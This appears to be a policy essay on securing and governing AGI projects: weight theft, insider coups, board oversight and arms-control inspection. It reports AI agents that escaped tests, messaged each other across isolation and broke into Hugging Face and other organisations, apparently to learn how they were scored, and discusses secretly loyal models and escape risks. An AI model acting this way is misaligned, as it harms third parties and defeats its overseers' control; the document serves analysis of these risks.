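The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, which fits what they say about themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted ASL-3, a standard on its own scale. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says ASL-3 aims to protect the weights from most attackers, but not from state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Google DeepMind's plans go up to SL4, and concludes that no company seems on track to stop states from stealing its weights by the time AI greatly accelerates AI research.

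Anthropic's later updates give that criticism some support. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The original goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, included physical security to match. Anthropic says it did not focus on that part but considers the goal broadly achieved.

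Anthropic thinks its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its main security goal, which now covers the physical security of data centres, has a target date of 1 July 2027, and the SL5 Task Force aims for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. If all these dates held, Anthropic would have AI worth a state's greatest effort at least a year before it could have SL5. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, also notes that the roadmap's dates are public goals, not binding commitments.

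The estimate of SL3 is an informed guess, because outsiders can hardly check a company's security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even in the best outside assessments, auditors do not draw extensively on non-public information.

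One reported breach suggests that even SL3 may be too high a rating. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. Gaining access to a model is much less serious than copying its weights. But the group apparently didn't need a state's resources to get in, and SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the company.

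### Whether China is already inside

Some people with contacts in the industry think states have already stolen model weights. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and former special forces operators, and visited data centres with some of them. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Insiders had told them earlier that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one researcher described a running joke that his laboratory was China's leading AI lab.

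Readers can check parts of this. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and a Chinese hacking group that sent fraudulent emails to OpenAI employees. These cases show that spies are trying, and sometimes succeeding, but not that anyone has taken a leading model's weights. The evidence for that comes from unnamed people, and Harris and Harris have blacked out some passages. They also argue for urgent government action to secure AI, which gives them a reason to present the situation starkly.

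Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar account in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025. He said security staff at AI companies had told him that China had probably penetrated the companies already, and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". He presented this as the gist of several conversations and didn't name the people or their companies. His sources should know their own defences well, but they may have been guessing about China's success. Some may also have spoken to Harris and Harris, so the two accounts may not be independent.

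The absence of an obvious Chinese copy is weak evidence that nothing was stolen. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a security official at one laboratory had dismissed worries about theft because no Chinese model resembled its work. The Harrises replied that a spy service wouldn't advertise what it had stolen. They are right, but this means that public evidence could hardly ever show them to be wrong. It is reasonable to conclude that leading companies are vulnerable to China, as they more or less admit in their own standards, and that nobody outside the intelligence services knows how much China has taken.

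National security professionals also described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, and then quietly sabotages the company while Chinese developers finish the work. A rival has less reason to destroy a project it hopes to copy, but that restraint disappears once it has the copy. An institution that discovers a theft should therefore prepare for sabotage too.

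### When a company's own agents break out

In 2026 AI agents, which are models that act through software without a person approving every step, escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. The best-documented case is an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

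In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test scored them. OpenAI had not ordered the attack, and the agents did not need to be hostile to Hugging Face to carry it out.

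In July of that year, Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in September Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident. A developer's agents also entered an Australian government portal that year.

These incidents are strong evidence that developers can't yet reliably contain their agents. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of hacking ability, where a company should most expect an escape. The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own systems. Developers could fairly answer that people made ordinary, correctable mistakes in setting up some of the tests. But people will make more mistakes, and more capable agents will be better at exploiting them.

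Breaking into Hugging Face is also different from an AI stealing its own weights, which would be a much worse failure. RAND designed its scale for human thieves, and it doesn't measure either danger directly. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, but leave measures specific to it for later versions of their standard. A network with no outside connection should help in any case, since it blocks both agents trying to get out and thieves trying to get in.

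A foreign government could easily mistake an escape for a deliberate attack. Suppose the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead of Hugging Face's. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of programs working together from an American company's systems. OpenAI might have sincerely denied responsibility, then had to admit a few days later that its agents had done it. Officials who already regard American models as offensive weapons could take the admission for a cover story.

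An explanation alone shouldn't change Chinese officials' minds much, because a guilty company would give the same one. Suppose they initially think there is a 10% chance that the intrusion was an accident. They then see the agents' logs, which they would find convincing in 80% of real accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. Their estimate should rise to 47%, which still leaves a deliberate attack slightly more likely. METR's investigation provided evidence of this kind, but it came more than six weeks after the attack. In a crisis between nuclear powers, that would probably be too late.

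Even officials who accepted the explanation would have learned that the company couldn't control its agents. Whether or not they accepted it, the incidents raise π, which in the simple test for an attack is the chance that the project will ruin the rival. After these incidents, a state could also break into a rival's systems and more plausibly blame runaway agents.

### Choosing between kinds of protection

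Some of the best protections against theft make a project easier to find or more alarming to its rivals. Under the SL5 draft, companies would have to use encrypted disks to move large amounts of data between weight enclaves, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A company that followed the draft would therefore tend to concentrate its largest training runs at one site, and an attacker would know where to strike.

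Keeping copies of the weights elsewhere would help the model survive, but each copy is another target for thieves. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of losing its copy to a thief and a 40% chance of destruction in an attack, independently of the others. With three sites instead of one, the chance that a thief gets the model rises from 5% to 14%, while the chance that an attack destroys every copy falls from 40% to 6%. A sealed backup that nobody uses would be a good compromise, because it needs little space and few people. But it wouldn't replace a destroyed data centre, so the project would still stop for a while.

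A company also has to decide how much to say about its defences. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap so that attackers don't learn about its current protections. If a company published the general security standard it follows and let auditors confirm that it does, it could discourage weaker thieves and show other governments that it takes theft seriously.

Announcing a move to SL5 would be riskier. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for companies approaching fully automated AI research. A rival that heard a company had begun the six-month switch could infer that AGI was near and that its own spies would soon lose their access. An early strike might then look attractive. The company could avoid this signal by introducing the protections routinely, years earlier, but its research would then slow while its competitors' did not. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and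 Harris that he thought executives had already weighed this and decided that falling behind was worse than poor security, though he admitted he was guessing.

State guards could deal with threats that no company can handle, such as the armed break-in and military takeover on RAND's list of ways to steal weights. But soldiers and air defences around a data centre would make it look like a military installation, so a foreign government could more easily justify attacking it. The guards would also answer to the state, which could then seize the model without fighting its way in.

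Less conspicuous government help would avoid some of these drawbacks. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments share classified intelligence about threats, adapt staff vetting to AI companies, and pay for protections that a company couldn't justify commercially. None of this would be visible by satellite, and the company would still control access to its site. But it would do little against missiles, and it is only available to an institution whose host government has a capable intelligence service and is willing to help. An international body would probably have to get that help from one of its members, and the others might fear that member more than they fear theft.

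## Testing who commands the project

Good security keeps outsiders away from an AGI, but it doesn't stop the people entitled to give it orders from misusing it. Somebody inside the institution has to notice the misuse and be able to stop it. Rivals also care about this, because the chance that a project ruins them depends partly on who commands it and who might command it next.

### Yudkowsky's six criteria

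In 2017 an AI researcher asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, what a good AGI project would look like. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, his answer, sets out six criteria and grades for each. MIRI published it in May 2022, and a colleague explained in a comment on it that the staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with. In 2017 MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

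Several of the criteria refer to alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

| Criterion | Token | Improving | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People who reject the whole idea of aligning AI do not hold power | A contract gives control of the technology to a group that understands alignment, instead of the board | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands the danger | No local authority could step in and undo the safety measures |
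| Research closure | Staff can keep a discovery secret at moderate personal cost | A closed group guards sensitive work with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people see only what they need | – |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | The project encrypts its work, and staff sign secrecy agreements | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort | Military-grade protection |
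| Commitment to the common good | Members don't openly praise dictatorship, and the project doesn't answer directly to "Trump or Putin" | Leaders openly favour being kind to people, and would release a cancer cure if they had one | Leaders commit to a long-term goal for all of humanity, and put avoiding harm before their own bright ideas | – |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically obey | Safety research is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect some difficulty | A proven expert leads the work with almost unlimited influence, and everyone expects it to be terribly hard | – |
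| Resources | Enough money and talent to attract more | The project can reach an unusual goal a year before the field | A two-year lead over everyone | One project that most good researchers want to join, with weaker competitors |

Yudkowsky advises against aiming for the "excellent" grade in security. Only an organization with military force can provide military-grade protection, and he doubts that such an organization could meet his standards for trustworthy command and commitment to the common good. This is a serious objection to accepting state guards in order to reach SL5, since the state could then take over the project.

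He is no more hopeful about excellent command. A project would qualify if Iceland's government suddenly grasped the danger and authorized and protected it, but he thinks trying to arrange this would probably make matters worse. For resources, he adds a further grade, "unrealistic", for a single global project that dwarfs all others and can spend ten extra years on alignment. He tells readers not to attempt it.

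Much of the list depends on his views about alignment. His standards for closure and security assume that for at least a year the project will have an AGI it can't yet trust with the one task that would stop others from destroying the world. During that time, anyone who got the code could remove the safety measures and cause a catastrophe. A reader who expects alignment to be easier, or thinks the world could survive a leak, can accept less secrecy.

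Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard for the common good assumes that one authority will keep a veto over every use of superhuman AI. He therefore asks its leaders to commit to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Of his criteria, the one for alignment depends most on him. In 2017 he wrote that a new project would basically have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares to get alignment right, though he would not rule out a project led by the researcher Paul Christiano. Outsiders can't apply this test unless they already accept his judgement of people.

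The criterion of trustworthy command is more widely useful because Yudkowsky asks who has practical control of the technology as well as who has legal control. These may be different people, as OpenAI's directors discovered.

None of Yudkowsky's six criteria concerns how the project looks to its rivals. An adequate project would work in secret, lead everybody by two years and have a plan for humanity's long-term future. Yudkowsky was trying to prevent extinction by uncontrolled AI, so the omission is understandable, but a project could meet the criteria and still be the one a foreign government most wanted to attack.

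### How insiders could take power

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and those people sometimes refuse orders. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the departures caused an outcry that badly damaged Nixon.

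Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize a country. They describe three ways in which it might help:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An army in a hurry buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. The head of state then gives an illegal order, and the robots obey.
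- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive tells the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on, until the armed forces buy a system that has it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best AI for themselves and use it for hacking, propaganda, weapons design and political strategy.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much help such people might have by taking a forecast of the largest AI company's computing power in 2030, 10²³ operations a second, and dividing it by estimates for a human brain, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is between 1 million and 10 billion digital workers. Even the low figure is far larger than the staff of any AI company, though the calculation assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

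Replacing employees also removes possible whistleblowers. Suppose each person who works on a model has a 2% chance of noticing a secret loyalty and reporting it. With 200 people, the chance that somebody reports it is 98%. With ten it is 18%, and with three it is 6%. A company can lose this protection gradually through ordinary automation, without anybody planning a coup.

Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try this. They also say that it needs AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, whose attempts at deception were basic and easy to discover. Their argument is a forecast, but a company would have to build the safeguards before it knew whether the forecast was right. They recommend:

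- rules that AI systems must obey the law and refuse to help anybody get round security or insert a secret loyalty
- outside audits, with access to a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code used to train it
- security that works against the most senior executives, for instance by requiring several people's permission to use a model without its safeguards
- separate teams for separate stages of development, and a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that staff can detect tampering
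- military AI from several suppliers, with no single person in command of enough of it to stage a coup
- access to the best systems for employees, auditors and legislators from all the main parties.

What auditors can find depends on the access they get. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An auditor with only a customer's access to a model would therefore provide little protection against a secret loyalty.

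A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Company policy is the easiest to change. A government that buys AI under a contract can't change the supplier's terms alone, and laws are hard to pass and to repeal. Davidson and colleagues answer that many people who might seize power would try only if they had an easy chance. That seems plausible, so even a removable safeguard is worth having, though it would do much less to stop someone who had planned a coup from the start.

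Yudkowsky wants a closed group to guard the most powerful research systems, because a leak might be fatal. Davidson and his colleagues fear such a group, and want many employees and independent auditors to have access to the same systems. A project could reduce this conflict by letting people use and inspect a model under supervision without letting them copy it. But auditors looking for secret loyalties need to see the training methods, which are easier to steal than the weights.

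Yudkowsky also thinks an adequate board would not object if the technical leaders stood ready to erase the disks holding the AI, in case the board decided to release the AI to everyone. This would let a few people overrule the board, but only to destroy the system, which is much less dangerous than letting them control it.

### Checks inside a government project

A national government would need to restrain its own officials as well as the engineers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make AGI development safer if the United States puts it under direct government control, but takes no position on whether the country should do so.

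In her organisation chart, technical teams would report dangerous capabilities to the board and to named officials in the executive branch. They would also inform an internal audit team, which would look for weaknesses in the safety work, and a risk monitoring team, which would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage. The people who estimate the risk would not decide how much of it to accept. Another body would follow China's progress and plan for crises. It would stay separate from the teams building AGI, which would otherwise have a reason to exaggerate how close China was.

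An emergency halt would begin at the bottom:

1. A member of the technical staff who saw signs of imminent danger would tell a designated contact, who would stop the training run. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever held it would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them.
2. Within an hour, the person who asked for the halt would justify it to the compliance and risk monitoring teams.
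3. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours.
4. The board would decide whether to resume training or extend the pause.

The president could also order an immediate halt. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that junior staff might use their power to sabotage the project, but thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage. Toyota similarly lets any worker who suspects a fault stop the production line. Fast reporting also has a precedent. In 1959 the American government set up a system for sending critical intelligence to the president, and within a year the usual delay fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

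The project would need the board's approval to continue at four points: before the main training began, after it ended, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model received new powers, such as access to more data. Each time, the technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was acceptably safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding, because experts who can only advise are easy to ignore. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the committee considering how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their recommendations. The board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites has more power, since the Department of Energy must give it access to the sites and reply to its recommendations, though the department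 can still reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for civilian reactors, is the closest to what she proposes.

A law can make a board's decisions binding without protecting its members from dismissal. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. An AGI board whose members had reason to fear the same would probably hesitate to stop a project the president wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse asks the project to prepare for an attempted coup by its own members, but otherwise leaves the concentration of power outside her paper's scope. Her checks therefore need Davidson and colleagues' additions, which include oversight by legislators and courts and a rule that the legislature must approve top appointments and removals.

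She also concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove that a model much more advanced than those of 2025 is safe, so a project that followed her rules would have to pause, perhaps for a long time. The rules would hold only if a government were willing to let AGI come later, possibly while China continued.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board didn't need investors' permission because it governed the non-profit that controlled the company. Altman was back within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

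Toner later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that no single event had led to the decision. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman told the same court that he did not accept witnesses' descriptions of him as dishonest.

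The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his testimony under oath in October 2025. While he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from another executive, Mira Murati. Sutskever repeated several of her claims about other people without checking with those people.

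Sutskever called the process rushed and said the board was inexperienced. But Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports his testimony that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. Even so, he had relied on Murati's word for several claims, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

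The directors had legal control of OpenAI but little practical control. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Sutskever disagreed and signed a letter supporting Altman's return to save the company.

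This is good evidence that a board can lose to a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence that all boards must lose. The directors used their power against the head of a very successful company, and they might have kept more of the staff's support if they had offered firsthand evidence and a public explanation. The revolt also complicates the advice to spread power among employees, since employees here used theirs to restore the chief executive. A company that had replaced most of its staff with AI would face no such revolt, but its board would also have fewer people like Murati to learn from.

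At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against him, Altman said that OpenAI's founders hadn't wanted any one person to control AGI. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he also testified that when Musk's co-founders asked who would inherit his control of OpenAI, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman was defending himself, so his testimony isn't neutral, but anyone judging a project should also ask who would inherit control of it. Sutskever expects that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will be very good at gaining power, and compares choosing that person to choosing between politicians.

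### What companies promised and did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new policy dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was less sudden than it looked, because the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious company was getting ahead, as Hastings-Woodhouse had noted in 2025.

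One argument for the new policy is that if one careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. Another is that a promise nobody expects a company to keep is worth little. But the new policy makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when safety work is most likely to suffer.

Both leading American companies then paused some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's wider pause followed in September, and on 30 November Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks.

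These pauses are the best recent evidence that AI companies can restrain themselves. No court or regulator ordered them, and they delayed companies that were competing for a great deal of money. Anthropic paused in August, six months after it dropped its pledge, so a company may do more than its written policy requires.

But these pauses were easier than one on the verge of AGI would be. OpenAI paused after the attack on Hugging Face and a further escape, when the danger was hard to deny. Each company decided for itself when to resume. If AI were speeding up research tenfold, a six-week pause would give up more than a year of ordinary progress, which companies would find much harder to accept.

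On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Breaking it would embarrass a company, and it may lead investors and employees to expect these arrangements, but it would not help a director whom the chief executive ignored. Some of the signatories had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

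Illinois has an AI audit law, which gives audits a legal force that the accord lacks. How much the law restrains a company will depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether a bad report stops anything. A state law would also do little to restrain a federal project.

### Signs of a paper safeguard

These histories suggest some warning signs:

- The person whom the safeguard should restrain can suspend it, or dismiss those who enforce it.
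- The overseers depend on that person for their information. OpenAI's directors had to rely on screenshots that one executive passed to another.
- Nobody has said what would trigger it. In 2025 xAI named the tests it would use to look for dangerous capabilities, but not the scores that would lead to action.
- Nobody has rehearsed it. The State Department practises sending its critical messages in under ten minutes, and an AGI project could practise stopping a training run in the same way.
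- It lapses under competition.
- Using it would destroy the institution, so everyone knows that the overseers will hesitate.

A safeguard can show one of these signs and still work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses were entirely within their leaders' control, yet they happened. The best evidence for a safeguard is that it has stopped leaders from doing something they wanted to do. It would be especially convincing if someone's refusal became public and they kept their job afterward.

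### Grading a company and a government

The table grades OpenAI and a possible American government project on Yudkowsky's six criteria and on two tests drawn from Davidson and colleagues and from Hastings-Woodhouse. Yudkowsky did not assign the grades. The government project exists only in proposals, so most of its grades are unknown.

| Test | OpenAI | US government project |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Token. Its leaders admit that people could lose control of AI, but in 2023 its board could not make a dismissal last | Unknown. It has no named commanders |
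| Research closure | At least token. OpenAI chooses what to publish, but how far it separates its teams is unknown | Unknown. States can classify research, but Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project |
| Operational security | Improving. An outside estimate puts leading developers at about SL3, and its own agents escaped in July 2026 | Unknown. It could use vetted staff and state guards |
| Common good | Token. Altman says no one person should control AGI, but former colleagues questioned his honesty | Below token if it answered directly to President Trump, by Yudkowsky's wording. Otherwise unknown |
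| Alignment mindset | Token to improving. OpenAI paused training after failures, but whether its safety staff could overrule its leaders is unknown | Unknown |
| Resources | Token to improving. It builds leading models but has shown no one-year lead | Unknown. Hastings-Woodhouse says emergency powers might let it monopolise computing, though lawyers dispute this |
| Protection against a coup | Unknown | Unknown |
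| Power to halt | Shown in 2026, but voluntary | Unknown. A president could order a halt, but no board with binding powers exists |

OpenAI's column looks worse partly because there is more evidence about it. An "unknown" shouldn't count in a government's favor, since several of the unknowns concern dangers that are greater when the commander also controls an army. Averaging the grades would also be a mistake, because excellent security makes an untrustworthy commander more dangerous by keeping out anyone who might have interfered.

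The same table can help assess proposals to nationalise a company. Yudkowsky argues that when two projects merge, the result has the weaker grade on each criterion, because it includes unvetted people or puts a secretive team inside an open organisation. A government that took over OpenAI would get its researchers and computers, and could add guards and security clearances. But it would also inherit OpenAI's weaknesses in alignment, and the project would have a commander whose grade is still unknown.

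## Convincing rivals of restraint

An institution that planned to dominate everybody would still promise never to use AGI against anyone, just as an institution with no such plan would, so rivals can learn almost nothing from the promise alone. Even a sincere promise covers only the people who make it, and their successors could break it once nobody was strong enough to punish them (the commitment problem). To reassure its rivals, an institution has to show what it intends today and make it difficult to change course later.

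### What makes a promise believable

A costly signal is an act that an honest institution is much more willing to perform than a dishonest one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that an AGI project aims at domination. The project then tells foreign governments about every software flaw its model has found, including flaws that its own country's spies were using. If 80% of peaceful projects would do this but only 20% of aggressive ones, the rival should lower its estimate to 14%. A speech that both kinds of project would give should leave the estimate at 40%.

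By this test, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were weak signals of peaceful intent. They cost money, but a company bent on domination would also stop to repair a system it couldn't control.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that reputations change slowly. Foreign governments believe actions over words and can nearly always find something that confirms their suspicions. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Renewable access to a model would fit this advice better than a one-time gift of technology.

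Shared control goes further, because it stops the holder from acting alone. From 1959 to 1963, a British and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch the Thor nuclear missiles in England. An AGI project could similarly encrypt its model weights and split the key between two governments. But anyone who had copied the weights before they were encrypted could use that copy without the key.

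Limits that take a long time to undo do the most to make promises about the future credible. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in two or three months. The deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium extended that to about a year. If Iran had broken the limits and inspectors had noticed within a month, other governments would have had about 11 months to respond. The American side of the bargain was much easier to reverse. President Trump left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and restored the sanctions within months.

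AI companies can quickly reverse most of the limits they set on themselves. A company can rewrite a safety policy in an afternoon, but a large data centre takes a year or more to build. A limit on the size of data centres would therefore give rivals far more warning than a rule about how companies use them. The size limit would weaken over time, though, as better methods reduced the computing power a project needs.

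### Openness that helps an attacker

Governments often say they are reluctant to limit weapons because the other side might cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that either side could remove this fear by allowing inspections. They argue that states refuse because the access that proves compliance may also show the other side how to attack.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Leaving out the discount for time, the state that might arm keeps to a deal if

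(λ + t × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period
- t is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded
- S is what the cheater forfeits when the deal ends
- G is what it gains if the effort succeeds
- k is the cost of the effort.

If S = 20, G = 60 and k = 1, and a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, the monitor must detect at least 17% of unfinished efforts to deter the other side from cheating. At a 30% chance of success, it must detect at least 79%. A fast-moving technology therefore needs much more intrusive inspection.

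The deal also has to be safe for the state being inspected. If inspectors learn too much, their government may do better by attacking, or by building weapons suited to the weaknesses they found. A workable deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating without creating these risks, and for some technologies no level of openness does both. Coe and Vaynman expect this conflict to be worst for items that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, and for inspections at sites that hold other secrets.

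In their model, two states could always reach a deal if inspection revealed only whether each was complying, however great the temptation to cheat. A state that cheated would face the same response as it would without a deal, and until then both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Even an AGI that gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage would not by itself rule out an agreement. But the model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Real inspectors of AI probably would, because the same chips can train a customer-service system or a hacking system.

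The historical cases support the theory fairly well. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what inspectors saw to overthrow him. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Similarly, a country that refuses inspectors may have no secret AGI project. Between the world wars, governments managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

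### Inspectors inside a data centre

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, and each let the other inspect its largest data centres.

| What inspectors do | What they learn about compliance | What an attacker could use |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips and record their types | The largest run the site could do | How much the country would lose if the site stopped |
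| Read power and network meters for months | Whether the chips work together on one long run | When a run is nearly finished, so that sabotage wastes the most work |
| Check the chips' memory against training records | Whether the company has declared its large runs | Training methods, unless a sealed computer does the checking |
| Read research code and logs | Whether AI is designing its own successors | Methods that a thief could remember and take home |
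| Tour the power and cooling rooms | Almost nothing | Which few machines would stop the whole site |
| Interview staff | Whether anyone knows of secret work | Whom to bribe or threaten |

An agreement could provide for a count of the chips at a site without a tour. An attacker would learn fairly little from the count, since satellites already show where the largest sites are and roughly how much power they use. Inspecting these sites raises the risk of theft and cyberattack more than the risk of a missile strike, so the host should worry most about code, networks and staff.

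Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a company used 1% of a site's chips for a forbidden run, a check of 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how such a check might work. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights it was processing, and the company would later have to produce a training record that led to the same fingerprint. A computer that both sides trusted could do the comparison without showing anyone the weights. Chip makers would first have to protect this function against tampering.

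A company would still pass all these checks if it moved the forbidden run to an undeclared site. To detect this, inspectors would need a register that tracks advanced chips from the factory onwards, or their government would have to rely on spies.

The trade-off is also likely to differ between the two countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and keeps sensitive work at government sites. The same inspection would therefore be riskier for China than for the United States, and China might accept only a weaker agreement.

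Counting chips or reading electricity meters would not verify a promise about how an AI is used. A million copies working on customers' accounts would look much like a million copies planning a cyberattack. An institution can prove that it has kept its system below a certain size far more easily than it can prove that a large system is being used peacefully.

### Making military AI recognisable

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical, and economies and armed forces increasingly depend on it. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's army, but inspecting an advanced AI model closely enough to verify compliance would reveal algorithms, training data and plans for its use.

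Vaynman and Volpe propose making the military uses of AI easy to recognise, rather than restricting AI itself. They draw on the history of rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s the armed forces kept their missiles in hardened underground silos and space agencies kept their launchers above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

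An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would create such differences on purpose. Members would put cryptographic watermarks in military AI, run it on separate chips or isolated networks, and make its decisions easier for people to audit. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to receive military AI from members. Companies might join to win government customers or to avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical companies similarly faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

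A watermark can identify a system as military, but a system without one could still be military. Chinese officials saw Mythos Preview as a potential weapon even though it came from a commercial company. Vaynman and Volpe also set conditions that exclude the most dangerous case. Any secret lead must be short, cheating must bring only a limited advantage, and the first country to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its adversaries. Their cartel might calm an ordinary arms race in AI-equipped weapons, but a government that feared total defeat would need something stronger.

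In her recent book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Such an opportunity may be brief, so inspection methods would have to be ready beforehand.

### When holding back pays

A rival will find restraint easier to believe if it can see that restraint is in the holder's own interest. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when restraint would be in a country's own interest, using a model of two identical countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. The model assumes that one of them is certain to reach AGI first.

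- The winner receives A, and the other country receives B.
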